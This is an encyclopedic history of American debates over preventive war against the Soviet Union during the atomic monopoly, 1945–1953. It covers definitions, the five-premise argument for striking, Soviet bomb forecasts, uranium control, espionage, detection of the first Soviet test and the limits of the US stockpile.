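# Preventive war debates during the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1953

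## The American atomic monopoly and the meaning of preventive war

From July 1945 until 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. For some years after that, it still had far more of them than the Soviet Union and far better means of dropping them. During this period a minority of officers, officials, scientists and philosophers, most of them American, argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before its advantage ran out. Most of them wanted some form of preventive war, which is a war that a state starts because it expects a later war, or a later balance of power, to be worse, though no attack is imminent. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both rejected the idea. Researchers who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, have returned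 to the period because a state with a short-lived lead in AGI might face the same temptation. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could push states into war.

### From Hiroshima to the hydrogen bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet bomb project had been small until then. According to the historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Joseph Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as an anti-Soviet move meant to give Washington the upper hand in the postwar settlement. On 20 August, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet effort into a crash program.

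The United States and the Soviet Union had just won a war as allies, but their alliance broke down over Eastern Europe, where the Soviet army remained and Moscow tightened its control over one government after another. Many Western leaders had watched Europe give way to Hitler in the 1930s and thought they should confront Stalin early. But the United States was demobilizing fast, which left them with fewer forces to do so. Talks at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control opened in 1946 and failed.

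In February of that year George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, sent home the "long telegram" that became the basis of containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion and waiting for the Soviet system to change, without attacking it. Containment became official policy under Truman and, with changes, remained so under Eisenhower. People who wanted a preventive war mostly agreed with Kennan that the Soviet Union was hostile, but they doubted that the United States could safely wait.

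In the spring of 1948 Soviet forces began to interfere with road and rail traffic to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and by late June they had closed the land routes. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, and the Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty.

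The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency had thought probable. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite thermonuclear fuel. He also ordered a review of American strategy, which State and Defense Department officials finished that April as NSC-68. On 25 June North Korea invaded South Korea. American troops fought under the United Nations flag, China entered the war on North Korea's side in the autumn, and the fighting lasted until an armistice on 27 July 1953.

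Both the weapons and the leaders changed in late 1952 and 1953. On 1 November 1952 American scientists set off a thermonuclear device called "Mike" with a yield of 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and Stalin died on 5 March. In August the Soviet Union also tested a thermonuclear bomb, though Holloway classes it as an intermediate type and dates the first true Soviet superbomb to November 1955.

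### Monopoly and superiority

The Soviet test ended the atomic monopoly but had much less effect on the military balance. According to Soviet documents cited by Holloway, Soviet plants had made enough plutonium for a second bomb only by 1 November 1949, and for a third by 28 December, while the United States already had hundreds of bombs.

The United States was also better able to deliver its bombs. It had more long-range bombers, and it had airfields in Europe, Asia and North Africa from which they could reach Soviet cities. The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States and no aircraft carriers, so its bombers could have hit American cities only on one-way flights. The United States thus had atomic superiority, meaning that both sides had bombs but one had far more of them and could deliver them far better.

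For a country considering an attack, atomic superiority is a weaker position than monopoly. Before August 1949, American planners did not have to worry about Soviet atomic retaliation. Afterwards they faced some risk of it, and America's allies were exposed first. NSC-68, reprinted in the National Defense University volume *Forging the Strategy of Containment*, already questioned whether Britain, with its weak air defenses, could serve much longer as the main base for an American air offensive.

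Some planners went on arguing for war after the Soviet Union had the bomb because they saw a new deadline. The monopoly had been a closing window, a period of military advantage that its holder expects to end, and the first Soviet test ended it. Planners then turned to the day when the Soviet Union could cripple the United States in a surprise attack, and argued for acting before it came. NSC-68 put that day in 1954, provided that the attack achieved surprise and that American defenses got no better than those already planned. The Korean War made people more willing to listen to the argument, and the thermonuclear tests made a wrong decision more dangerous, whether it was to strike or to wait. Some officers were still pressing the case on Eisenhower in 1954. In January 1955 he approved a statement of policy rejecting preventive war.

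### Preventive war and preemptive attack

*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, distinguishes preventive war from preemptive attack by motive. A state starts a preventive war because it would rather fight sooner than later, and launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack and it would rather strike first than second. Newspapers and politicians often use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably.

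Preemption and preventive war require different kinds of knowledge. To preempt, a government has to judge what the enemy intends to do in the next hours or days, usually under great time pressure. The relevant forces already exist, and it can try to count them. To justify a preventive war, it has to forecast what the enemy will be able to do in five or ten years, and what the enemy's leaders, possibly not the present ones, will want to do with that capability. Mueller and his RAND colleagues add that if an attack is still a long way off, a state can wait and preempt it later, so wanting to strike first is not a reason to attack now. The state needs another reason, such as a balance of forces that is turning against it.

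Definitions differ in how sure the attacker must be that war is coming. The Defense Department's dictionary, as RAND quotes it, required "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent attack for a strike to count as preemptive, and a belief that conflict was inevitable for a war to count as preventive. Mueller's team thought both tests too strict for analysis. A government may strike because it thinks an attack is likely, or because it thinks a future attack is merely possible but intolerable. They did, however, count a war as preventive only if the state that started it feared being attacked later. Other theorists also include wars fought to stop a decline in power itself, as does the definition at the start of this section. That broader meaning suits the American debate better, because its participants feared both Soviet bombing and a Soviet Union strong enough to make the United States back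 down in a crisis.

The strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, distinguishes preemption from preventive war more sharply than RAND does. He argues that in preemption the enemy has already decided on war, and the victim can only choose how to meet it, whereas preventive war is "a war of discretion." Gray adds another category, precautionary war, in which a state doesn't strongly believe that a threat is growing but attacks because it suspects one might appear some day.

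Bombing a factory years before it can produce an atomic bomb is preventive, however urgent the attack may feel to the government that orders it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak shows how such an attack can be confused with a preemptive one. The RAND study describes the raid as a classic preventive attack, but elsewhere treats it as a borderline case because Israeli leaders thought they had to strike at once or lose the chance. Israel was about to lose an opportunity, but Iraq was not about to attack, so the deadline did not make the strike preemptive.

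Bombers on a runway are harder to classify. Destroying them is preemption if crews are fueling them for a raid that their government has ordered, but it is difficult to know whether the order has been given. Crews also fuel aircraft for exercises, or because they fear being attacked themselves, and an air force that strikes after mistaking this for preparation for a raid starts a war. Holloway describes this as a choice between the danger of going late and the danger of going early. If the same bombers stood empty, with no mission in prospect, a strike on them would be preventive. The label depends on what the attacker believes the enemy is about to do.

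Preventive and preemptive strikes are fairly easy to tell apart for the monopoly years. The Soviet Union could not have launched an atomic attack before August 1949, so an American first strike could have been preemptive only if the Soviet army had been about to invade, say, Western Europe. Any other American first strike would have been preventive.

Some doubt that the distinction between preemptive and preventive war is worth drawing. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), written by a University of Maryland scholar for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that the two categories merge for any leader who takes worst-case estimates seriously. A leader who is sure that war will come within ten years can see an enemy's rearmament as an attack already under way. On this view, the terms mainly express a moral judgment. People excuse preemption because war was coming anyway, and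 they condemn preventive war because someone chose it while peace was still possible.

That argument seems right about how leaders talk and why the labels matter to them, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the distinction. Inferring "they will attack" from "they are arming" requires a forecast, which can be wrong. The Soviet Union kept arming for four more decades and never attacked the United States.

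### Deterrence and ultimatum

Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh anything the attack could gain. An ultimatum threatens war unless the other side meets a demand, which in this debate was usually that Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. A government can avoid war by doing nothing when it faces a deterrent threat, but not when it faces an ultimatum. Strategists call using threats to change an opponent's behavior compellence.

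Whether proposing an ultimatum amounts to proposing a preventive war depends on what is supposed to follow a refusal, even if the person proposing it is confident that Moscow will give in without a fight. If the threat is sincere, the proposal is for a preventive war on the condition that Moscow refuses. If the threat is a bluff, the proposal is not for war, but it should include a plan for what to do if Moscow refuses. According to RAND, Americans who wanted to use the monopoly as leverage frequently went on to argue that if the attempt led to war, it was better to fight before the Soviet Union was armed. Those proposals belong with preventive war, even if the people making them hoped Moscow would give in.

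Deterrence also requires a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Neither side could take this ability for granted in the early 1950s, because bombers caught on the ground could not retaliate. NSC-68 warned that two large atomic forces facing each other in this condition might prove "an incitement to war," because whoever struck first would gain so much. This is why Truman and Eisenhower could both reject preventive war and still keep preemption available. Eisenhower said openly that he would act at once if a Soviet attack appeared imminent, while Truman was vaguer about preemption.

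Deterrence was also a newer idea than it seems in hindsight. The army officer and historian Gian Gentile (2000) argues in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that Truman and others later attributed a strategy of deterrence to years when American planners were thinking about how to win a war by destroying Soviet industry. The war plans he cites support his account of the planners. But planners write war plans in case deterrence fails, so the plans are poor evidence of what Truman hoped the bomb would do in peacetime.

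### First strikes under other names

Americans liked to think that their country did not strike first, and Gentile finds that officials who wanted it to do so were often cryptic about it. One method was to redefine when a war begins. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force, the main author of a 1947 volume of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of wartime bombing, wrote there that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Destroying that force before the enemy can use it is then "defensive action and not aggression." Under this rule, a strike on a half-built bomb factory is a response to an attack, and no strike would count as preventive war, though Anderson did not explain why Moscow could not apply the same rule to American bombers.

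The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll wanted something similar written into national policy. In its final report, of December 1947, it called on the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression." James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained in a covering letter to the White House that these passages concerned new legislation, which would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States. Retaliation ordinarily follows an attack, and Gentile takes the word as a hedge, a way to raise preventive war without quite endorsing it. Forrestal also wrote of "incipient attack," however, which could mean no more than bombers preparing to take off. His wording covers both those bombers and a weapons factory,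 and a president who adopted it would have had to decide alone how early to strike.

NSC-68 defined preventive war more carefully, as "a military attack not provoked by a military attack upon us or our allies." Read literally, this includes preemption, because a preemptive strike also comes before the enemy has attacked. A few paragraphs later, NSC-68 made an exception for a counterattack against a blow "on its way or about to be delivered." It separately rejected issuing an ultimatum, stating that the United States was not prepared to use the threat of its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements. Truman disliked the word "preventive" itself. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs.

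Historians have repeated the confusion between preventive and preemptive war. Gentile uses "preventive war" to mean striking an enemy that appeared to threaten the country with air attack, a definition loose enough to include preemption. One of his examples is Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who hinted in a secret 1948 memorandum at a surprise attack with biological weapons if there was evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use them first. That proposal is close to preemption, but Gentile reports that Ofstie also strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons in the same pages.

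## The argument for striking before the Soviet bomb

Advocates of preventive war made their case in lectures, memoranda and speeches, and few of them stated every step of it. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. The Soviet Union will soon have the atomic bomb.
2. Once it does, war with the United States is likely.
3. That war will be far worse than a war fought now.
4. The United States can win a war now, and winning would stop the Soviet bomb.
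5. Nothing cheaper than war will do.

A critic needed to refute only one of these premises to reject the conclusion, and the officials who opposed a strike did not all dispute the same one.

### The premises and their critics

Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans and operations, told the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. Gentile treats the speech as part of the case for preventive war. The most authoritative forecast against Wedemeyer's timetable came from Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb in complete secrecy. If he was right, a war in 1947 would have been fought to prevent a threat that would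 not arise until the 1960s.

Few people in Washington doubted that Moscow was hostile, but hostility does not make war likely. Many American officers assumed that if the Soviet Union chose war, it would open with a surprise air attack on American cities, probably with atomic bombs. Gentile calls this "reverse-preventive war" because the officers attributed to Moscow a plan that some of them wanted the United States to adopt.

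Kennan thought people with such fears misread the Soviet leaders. In the long telegram (reprinted in part by Air & Space Forces Magazine), he wrote that Soviet power, unlike Hitler's, took no unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. In his 1947 article *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (excerpted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War*), he added that nothing in their ideology compelled Soviet leaders to hurry. That November his Policy Planning Staff wrote, in the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation*, that many people had "vastly exaggerated" the danger of war, and that Moscow neither wanted nor expected war in the foreseeable future.

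An advocate of striking could reply that Stalin was cautious because he was weak, and that a Soviet bomb would end both the weakness and the caution. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, of April 1950, concluded instead that even a militarily superior Soviet Union would prefer methods short of all-out war as long as it thought they could work. But the intelligence offices of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented, and they also disagreed with one another.

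Later evidence from the Soviet side supports Kennan about the near term. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Stalin saw no immediate threat of an American attack in the late 1940s. Stalin expected another world war in twenty or thirty years, growing out of rivalries among the capitalist powers. He started to think it might come sooner only during the Korean War.

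The claim that a later war would be far worse is easier to accept. The CIA's 1950 estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 bombs by some time in 1953 and 200 by the end of 1955 at the latest, and cited a tentative judgment that 200 bombs on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. But both sides would also have more reason to avoid a more destructive war. The CIA thought Soviet leaders would attack only if they were virtually certain of achieving surprise and preventing retaliation, partly because they ran the whole country from Moscow and the regime might collapse if the city were destroyed. This objection depends on the American ability to retaliate, and the same estimate identified the greatest danger as a Soviet belief that one surprise attack could cripple that ability.

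The argument assumed that the United States could win the war and that winning would stop the Soviet bomb. The second assumption was harder to satisfy. Even military victory was doubtful. As Holloway notes, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities, and concluded in May 1949 that this would not be enough to win the war. Stopping the bomb would also have required keeping Soviet scientists from starting again after a victory. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Henry Stimson, then secretary of war, had already told Truman that the American position could not last indefinitely because many scientists in many countries knew parts of the discovery. Bombing a reactor would not have destroyed that knowledge, so a lasting solution would have meant occupying the country or inspecting it for decades.

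Containment was the main alternative to war. Kennan wrote in the long telegram that the United States could solve the Soviet problem without a general war. In another passage, reprinted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he called for containment that was "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant." Some people, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought threatening war might be enough. Kennan also distrusted threats, because a tactless one could leave the Kremlin unable to back down even when it saw good reason to.

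Advocates of a strike claimed that war now would be the smaller of two wars. Truman's remark that war prevents nothing except peace does not refute this claim if taken literally, but it does point to a real difference between the two wars, since the war now would be certain and the later one was a forecast. How likely the later war must be to justify starting one now is partly a matter of arithmetic.

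### When a strike would cost less than waiting

Let C1 be the losses from war now and C2 the losses from war later. Let p be the probability of the later war if the United States waits, and s the probability that a strike removes the danger for good.

Waiting has an expected cost of p × C2. Striking costs C1 for certain. If the strike fails, which has probability 1 − s, the later war remains as likely as before, so the expected cost of striking is C1 + (1 − s) × p × C2. Striking is cheaper when that sum is less than p × C2, which simplifies to:

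p > C1 / (s × C2)

Suppose, for illustration, that war now would do 10 units of harm, war later would do 100, and a strike has an even chance of ending the danger. Striking then does less expected harm than waiting if the chance of a later war is above 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2. Someone who puts that chance at one in four should favor a strike, with an expected harm of 22.5 against 25 for waiting. If they put it at one in ten, they should wait, because the expected harm is 10 from waiting and 15 from striking.

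Now suppose that the later war would bring losses of only 30 and that a strike has a 0.3 chance of success. The threshold becomes 10 / (0.3 × 30), or about 1.1. No probability is that high, so no forecast of war could justify the strike. Even if the later war were certain without a strike, the expected losses would be 30 from waiting and 31 from striking. Evidence that Stalin intended war could therefore justify a strike only if bombing were likely enough to prevent that war for s × C2 to be greater than C1.

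The formula assumes that a failed strike makes a later war no more likely, which favors striking. A Soviet government that had survived an American atomic attack would have had strong reasons to rebuild and take revenge. Suppose, in the first example, that a failed strike raises the probability of a later war to 0.6. The expected loss from striking is then 10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 40, and the threshold doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

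Treating p, the probability of a later war, and C2, its cost, as independent also favors the case for attacking. If deterrence works, a costlier war is less likely, so multiplying a high C2 by a p taken from a time before the bomb exaggerates the danger of waiting. But the formula also omits a danger of waiting, which is that a Soviet Union with the bomb might win crises without a war that it would otherwise have lost.

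C1 also depends on whose losses are counted. During the monopoly, an American attack would have killed large numbers of Soviet civilians, along with people in any country that the Soviet army then overran. A planner who counted only American lives would have greatly underestimated C1. Even with every life counted, many people believe it is wrong to kill civilians for what their government might do years later, so for them no value of p makes the strike acceptable.

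Gray thinks preventive war is occasionally necessary. He rejects the charge that it is immoral in general and wants governments to judge each case by its costs and benefits. He requires a high probability of military success and benefits far greater than the costs. If "far greater" means three times as great, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

The calculation also leaves out the option of deciding later. While the monopoly lasted, a president could wait another year, learn more about Soviet intentions and build more bombs. Waiting became dangerous only as the Soviets came close to having a bomb, so the case for striking in any particular year depended on a forecast of when they would have one.

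### How long the experts thought they had

The earliest well-known forecast was one of the best. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the American wartime research effort, advised Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to a history published by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. They hoped to forestall an arms race through openness rather than an attack, with all countries exchanging scientific information freely under an international organization whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory or plant.

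After Hiroshima, estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb diverged. The historian Michael Gordin collects many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Donald Steury traces the CIA's in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 | One or two years too early |
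| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a peacetime pace | Three to six years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About two years too late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65, if built in secret | Eleven to sixteen years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About two years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Up to four years too late |
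| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly four years too late |

Some of the errors depend on the date from which the forecast is counted. Bush and Conant predicted the Soviet bomb too early if they meant three or four years from 1944. But Stalin began his crash program in August 1945 and had a bomb four years later, so they were right about how long a determined effort would take. Gordin finds most of the forecasts similarly vague. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who gave that answer in 1945 were still giving it in 1947 and 1949.

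Gordin also observes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date. Groves knew more than anyone about the American project and was among the furthest off. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come," and admitted six years later that this had been a bad guess. The physicist Arthur Compton, another leader of the wartime project, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Bush and Conant, who had also been near the top of the American effort, were exceptions. Groves's mistake also came from his judgment of Soviet industry.

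Groves had consulted the companies that built the American plants, according to Vince Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. In May 1945 an official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant pound itself to pieces. On 1 June Groves heard four industrialists testify before the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on atomic policy. The president of DuPont thought that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated that it would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium by forcing a gas through millions of fine barriers.

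The testimony made Groves surer of his long estimate, though parts of it suggested a shorter one. The Soviet Union struggled to enrich uranium and, according to Holloway, had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. But its first bomb used plutonium, so the relevant estimate was DuPont's minimum of four or five years. By June 1948 Groves was telling readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

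Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviet Union would do things the American way. Gordin is less critical of Groves, finding that the obstacles he named, including ruined industry and scarce uranium, slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. Groves's mistake was to ask what such an economy could manage under normal conditions. Stalin could take factories from Eastern Europe and divert resources from hungry civilians without facing unrest. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in January 1946 Stalin instructed Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

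Kurchatov first promised the Soviet bomb for 1947, and Holloway calculates that the test came twenty months after the target date the government set in 1946.

### The attempt to corner uranium

The United States also tried to extend its monopoly by controlling uranium, which Groves believed was rare. In 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy up the world's supply. To hide the purchases from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. If the plan had worked, it would have kept the bomb out of Soviet hands without a war.

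In a letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of uranium output. This figure covered only what producing countries were then mining, though later writers sometimes take it as a share of all known uranium. His figures for ore still in the ground were much less reassuring. Russia and Argentina held 65 percent of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored costs. Groves thought that the Soviet Union probably could not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded," but within two months Stalin had told Kurchatov to disregard costs.

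Groves had already written to the chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, which supervised the Trust, that complete control of deposits was impossible. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he told the members that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, and that using the low-grade ore there would take a revolution in extraction technique. The committee reaffirmed the policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits, at least until the powers could reach a wider arrangement.

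The Soviet Union really was short of uranium at first. Holloway says that in August 1945 its leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Soviet scientists searching defeated Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The Red Army occupied the old mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that August. Europe's richest uranium deposits, according to the Historical Association, were just across the border in the Soviet zone of Germany, but nobody yet knew they were there. Miners extracted the first tons in April 1946. A history published by Wismut, the company that ran the mines, puts that year's output at only 17.2 tons, but Wismut's uranium went into the first Soviet bomb, and by 1950–51 the company had around 200,000 employees.

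The Trust's purchases probably delayed the Soviet bomb, and Gordin thinks they hampered the project significantly. They also misled American intelligence. CIA analysts knew that the Soviet Union lacked rich ore and believed that Western export controls were holding it back, so they assumed that the supply of uranium would limit what the project could achieve.

They had evidence that the ceiling was wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Chemists can use very pure calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that the only use for so much of it was nuclear. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of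 calcium a year.

In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. But they believed the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a project of that size, and concluded that it had at most a small pilot reactor. They based their estimate of Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys, and trusted it over a well-placed informant whose production figures matched wartime aerial photographs of the plant. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, were not used to relying on covert sources.

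The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate with further study. In 1946 the agency gave a range of 1950 to 1953, which began close to the actual date. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. Its director's July 1948 memorandum to Truman, available from the Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. The memorandum also reported that slow progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. That was plausible, since the project was behind Kurchatov's schedule, but it was still years ahead of the American forecast.

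### What the spies contributed

The forecasts also left out espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also warned that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet scientists could not have found this for themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Kurchatov and his chief designer were under pressure to finish quickly, so they copied the American design.

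Georgy Flerov, a physist on the Soviet project, estimated that spies had saved it one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Soviet scientists had some reason to play down the help they got from espionage, but William Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, also estimates a year or two. Fuchs could not supply plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors, and technical problems shut down the first production reactor for a year.

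Without espionage, the Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it and at least two years before the date the CIA considered most probable. Espionage therefore accounts for at most about half of the CIA's error. Analysts also underrated other Soviet advantages, including a strong prewar physics community and the knowledge, after Hiroshima, that a bomb would work.

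### Alert 112

The United States detected the Soviet test from the air; it had no agents inside the Soviet Union who could have reported it. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the Army Air Forces to detect foreign atomic explosions, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was operating routinely. If the Soviet Union had kept to its original schedule and tested a bomb around the start of 1948, the United States might have missed it and gone on believing it had a monopoly.

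On 3 September 1949 a WB-29 weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters that trapped particles from the air. Burr recounts that technicians in Alaska found radioactive traces on the filters, which set off the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. More American planes took samples, and the Royal Air Force flew to meet the contaminated air as it passed north of Scotland. The Navy collected radioactive debris from rainwater in Alaska and Washington, D.C.

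Chemists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, and at Los Alamos analyzed the samples. They found fission products, the fragments left when atoms split, and judged them to be no more than about a month old. The Air Force's detection office concluded that the explosion had come from a plutonium bomb. The Weather Bureau traced the winds backward and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August.

The CIA's estimate did not change even after the Soviet test. On 24 August, five days before the test, the agency had again named mid-1953 as the most probable date. Foreign Policy (2019) reported that on 9 September the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a memorandum about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, which he thought an atomic explosion in Asia might have caused. On 20 September his analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953. Three days later Truman announced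 the Soviet explosion.

The announcement probably stunned Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States could detect a test. They had wanted to keep theirs secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its weapons program. Truman had trouble believing the news of the Soviet test. He had thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement, and Houghton reports that he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it.

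In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months and had not been taken by surprise. This was true only if the CIA was judged by the mid-1950 date, which he had described to Truman as remotely possible. The committee's chairman read out the mid-1953 estimate, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate."

The first premise of the argument was therefore correct, and the Soviet bomb was closer than most advocates of preventive war could have shown. But a president who accepted the whole argument and trusted the CIA's dates would have thought in the summer of 1949 that he had at least ten months left, and more likely four years. He could not have learned of the error in time from the detection network, which could register a bomb only after it exploded. He also would not have known exactly what to attack. According to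 a document in the National Security Archive, American intelligence had evidence in July 1949 of a finished plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium, but the analysts warned that they might be misreading the evidence.

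## Whether the United States could have won such a war

The United States probably could not have won a preventive war during its atomic monopoly. To succeed, it would have had to defeat the Soviet Union, stop it from building a bomb and keep its army out of Western Europe. An atomic attack in the late 1940s would certainly have killed a great many people, but the United States had few bombs and was poorly prepared to drop even those, and most of its military planners did not expect bombing alone to end the war.

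### The stockpile

Defeating the Soviet Union would take an estimated 400 atomic bombs. In April 1947, Truman learned that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project in January, probably had the parts for seven and had assembled none. Someone who was present recalled that he "looked grim and gray," according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

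The officers who wrote war plans usually did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) reports that Truman refused to tell them the exact number, so several plans named far more targets than there were bombs. The first joint plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs to destroy 20 Soviet cities. The United States had nine bombs at the time, according to *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012).

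Production rose quickly from 1948. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts about 50 bombs in June 1948, 170 in 1949 and 292 in June 1950. Njolstad's figure of about 100 for the end of 1948 may be consistent with Battle's June count, since the stockpile was growing fast enough that it could have doubled in six months. Njolstad puts the total above 1,000 by the end of 1952, but some other counts for that year are closer to 800.

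| Year | Bombs | Ability to deliver them |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | A handful | One trained unit, the 509th Composite Group |
| 1946 | 9 | Strategic Air Command formed in March |
| 1947 | About 7 in April | 22 B-29s able to carry atomic bombs |
| 1948 | About 50 in June, perhaps 100 by December | 39 men needed over two days to assemble one bomb |
| 1949 | 170 | About 20 bombs in a first strike, nine days into a war |
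| 1950 | 292 in June | About 256 bombers, 80 picked crews and 6 assembly teams; 70 bombs in a first strike after six days |
| 1951 | More than 400 | First B-47 jet bombers arrived |
| 1952 | Roughly 800 to 1,000 | Fighters could carry the newer, smaller bombs |
| 1953 | More than 1,100 | Strategic Air Command had become the center of national strategy |

### From storage to target

In 1948 the United States stored its atomic bombs as parts. The only type in the stockpile was the Mark 3, a version of the Nagasaki bomb that weighed about 10,000 pounds. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the parts and would release them only on the president's order. Aircraft would then have carried them to bases overseas, where teams would have needed more than two days to assemble each bomb.

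Some of the bomb's parts also did not last. The bomb needed polonium to start its chain reaction, and polonium loses half its radioactivity in less than five months, so the Commission had to keep making more. The polonium came from the Hanford works, where for a time after the war technical trouble threatened to force a partial shutdown, as *American Diplomacy* notes.

Only specially modified bombers could carry the atomic bomb. The Fandom military history wiki counts 46 B-29s modified during and after the war, and another 19 later. Battle finds that only 22 were available in 1947, when just two of the Air Force's 55 combat groups were operationally effective. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had only half its full manpower. General Curtis LeMay took it over in October 1948 and dismissed its senior officers, but in 1949 only 44 percent of its aircraft were ready for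 combat.

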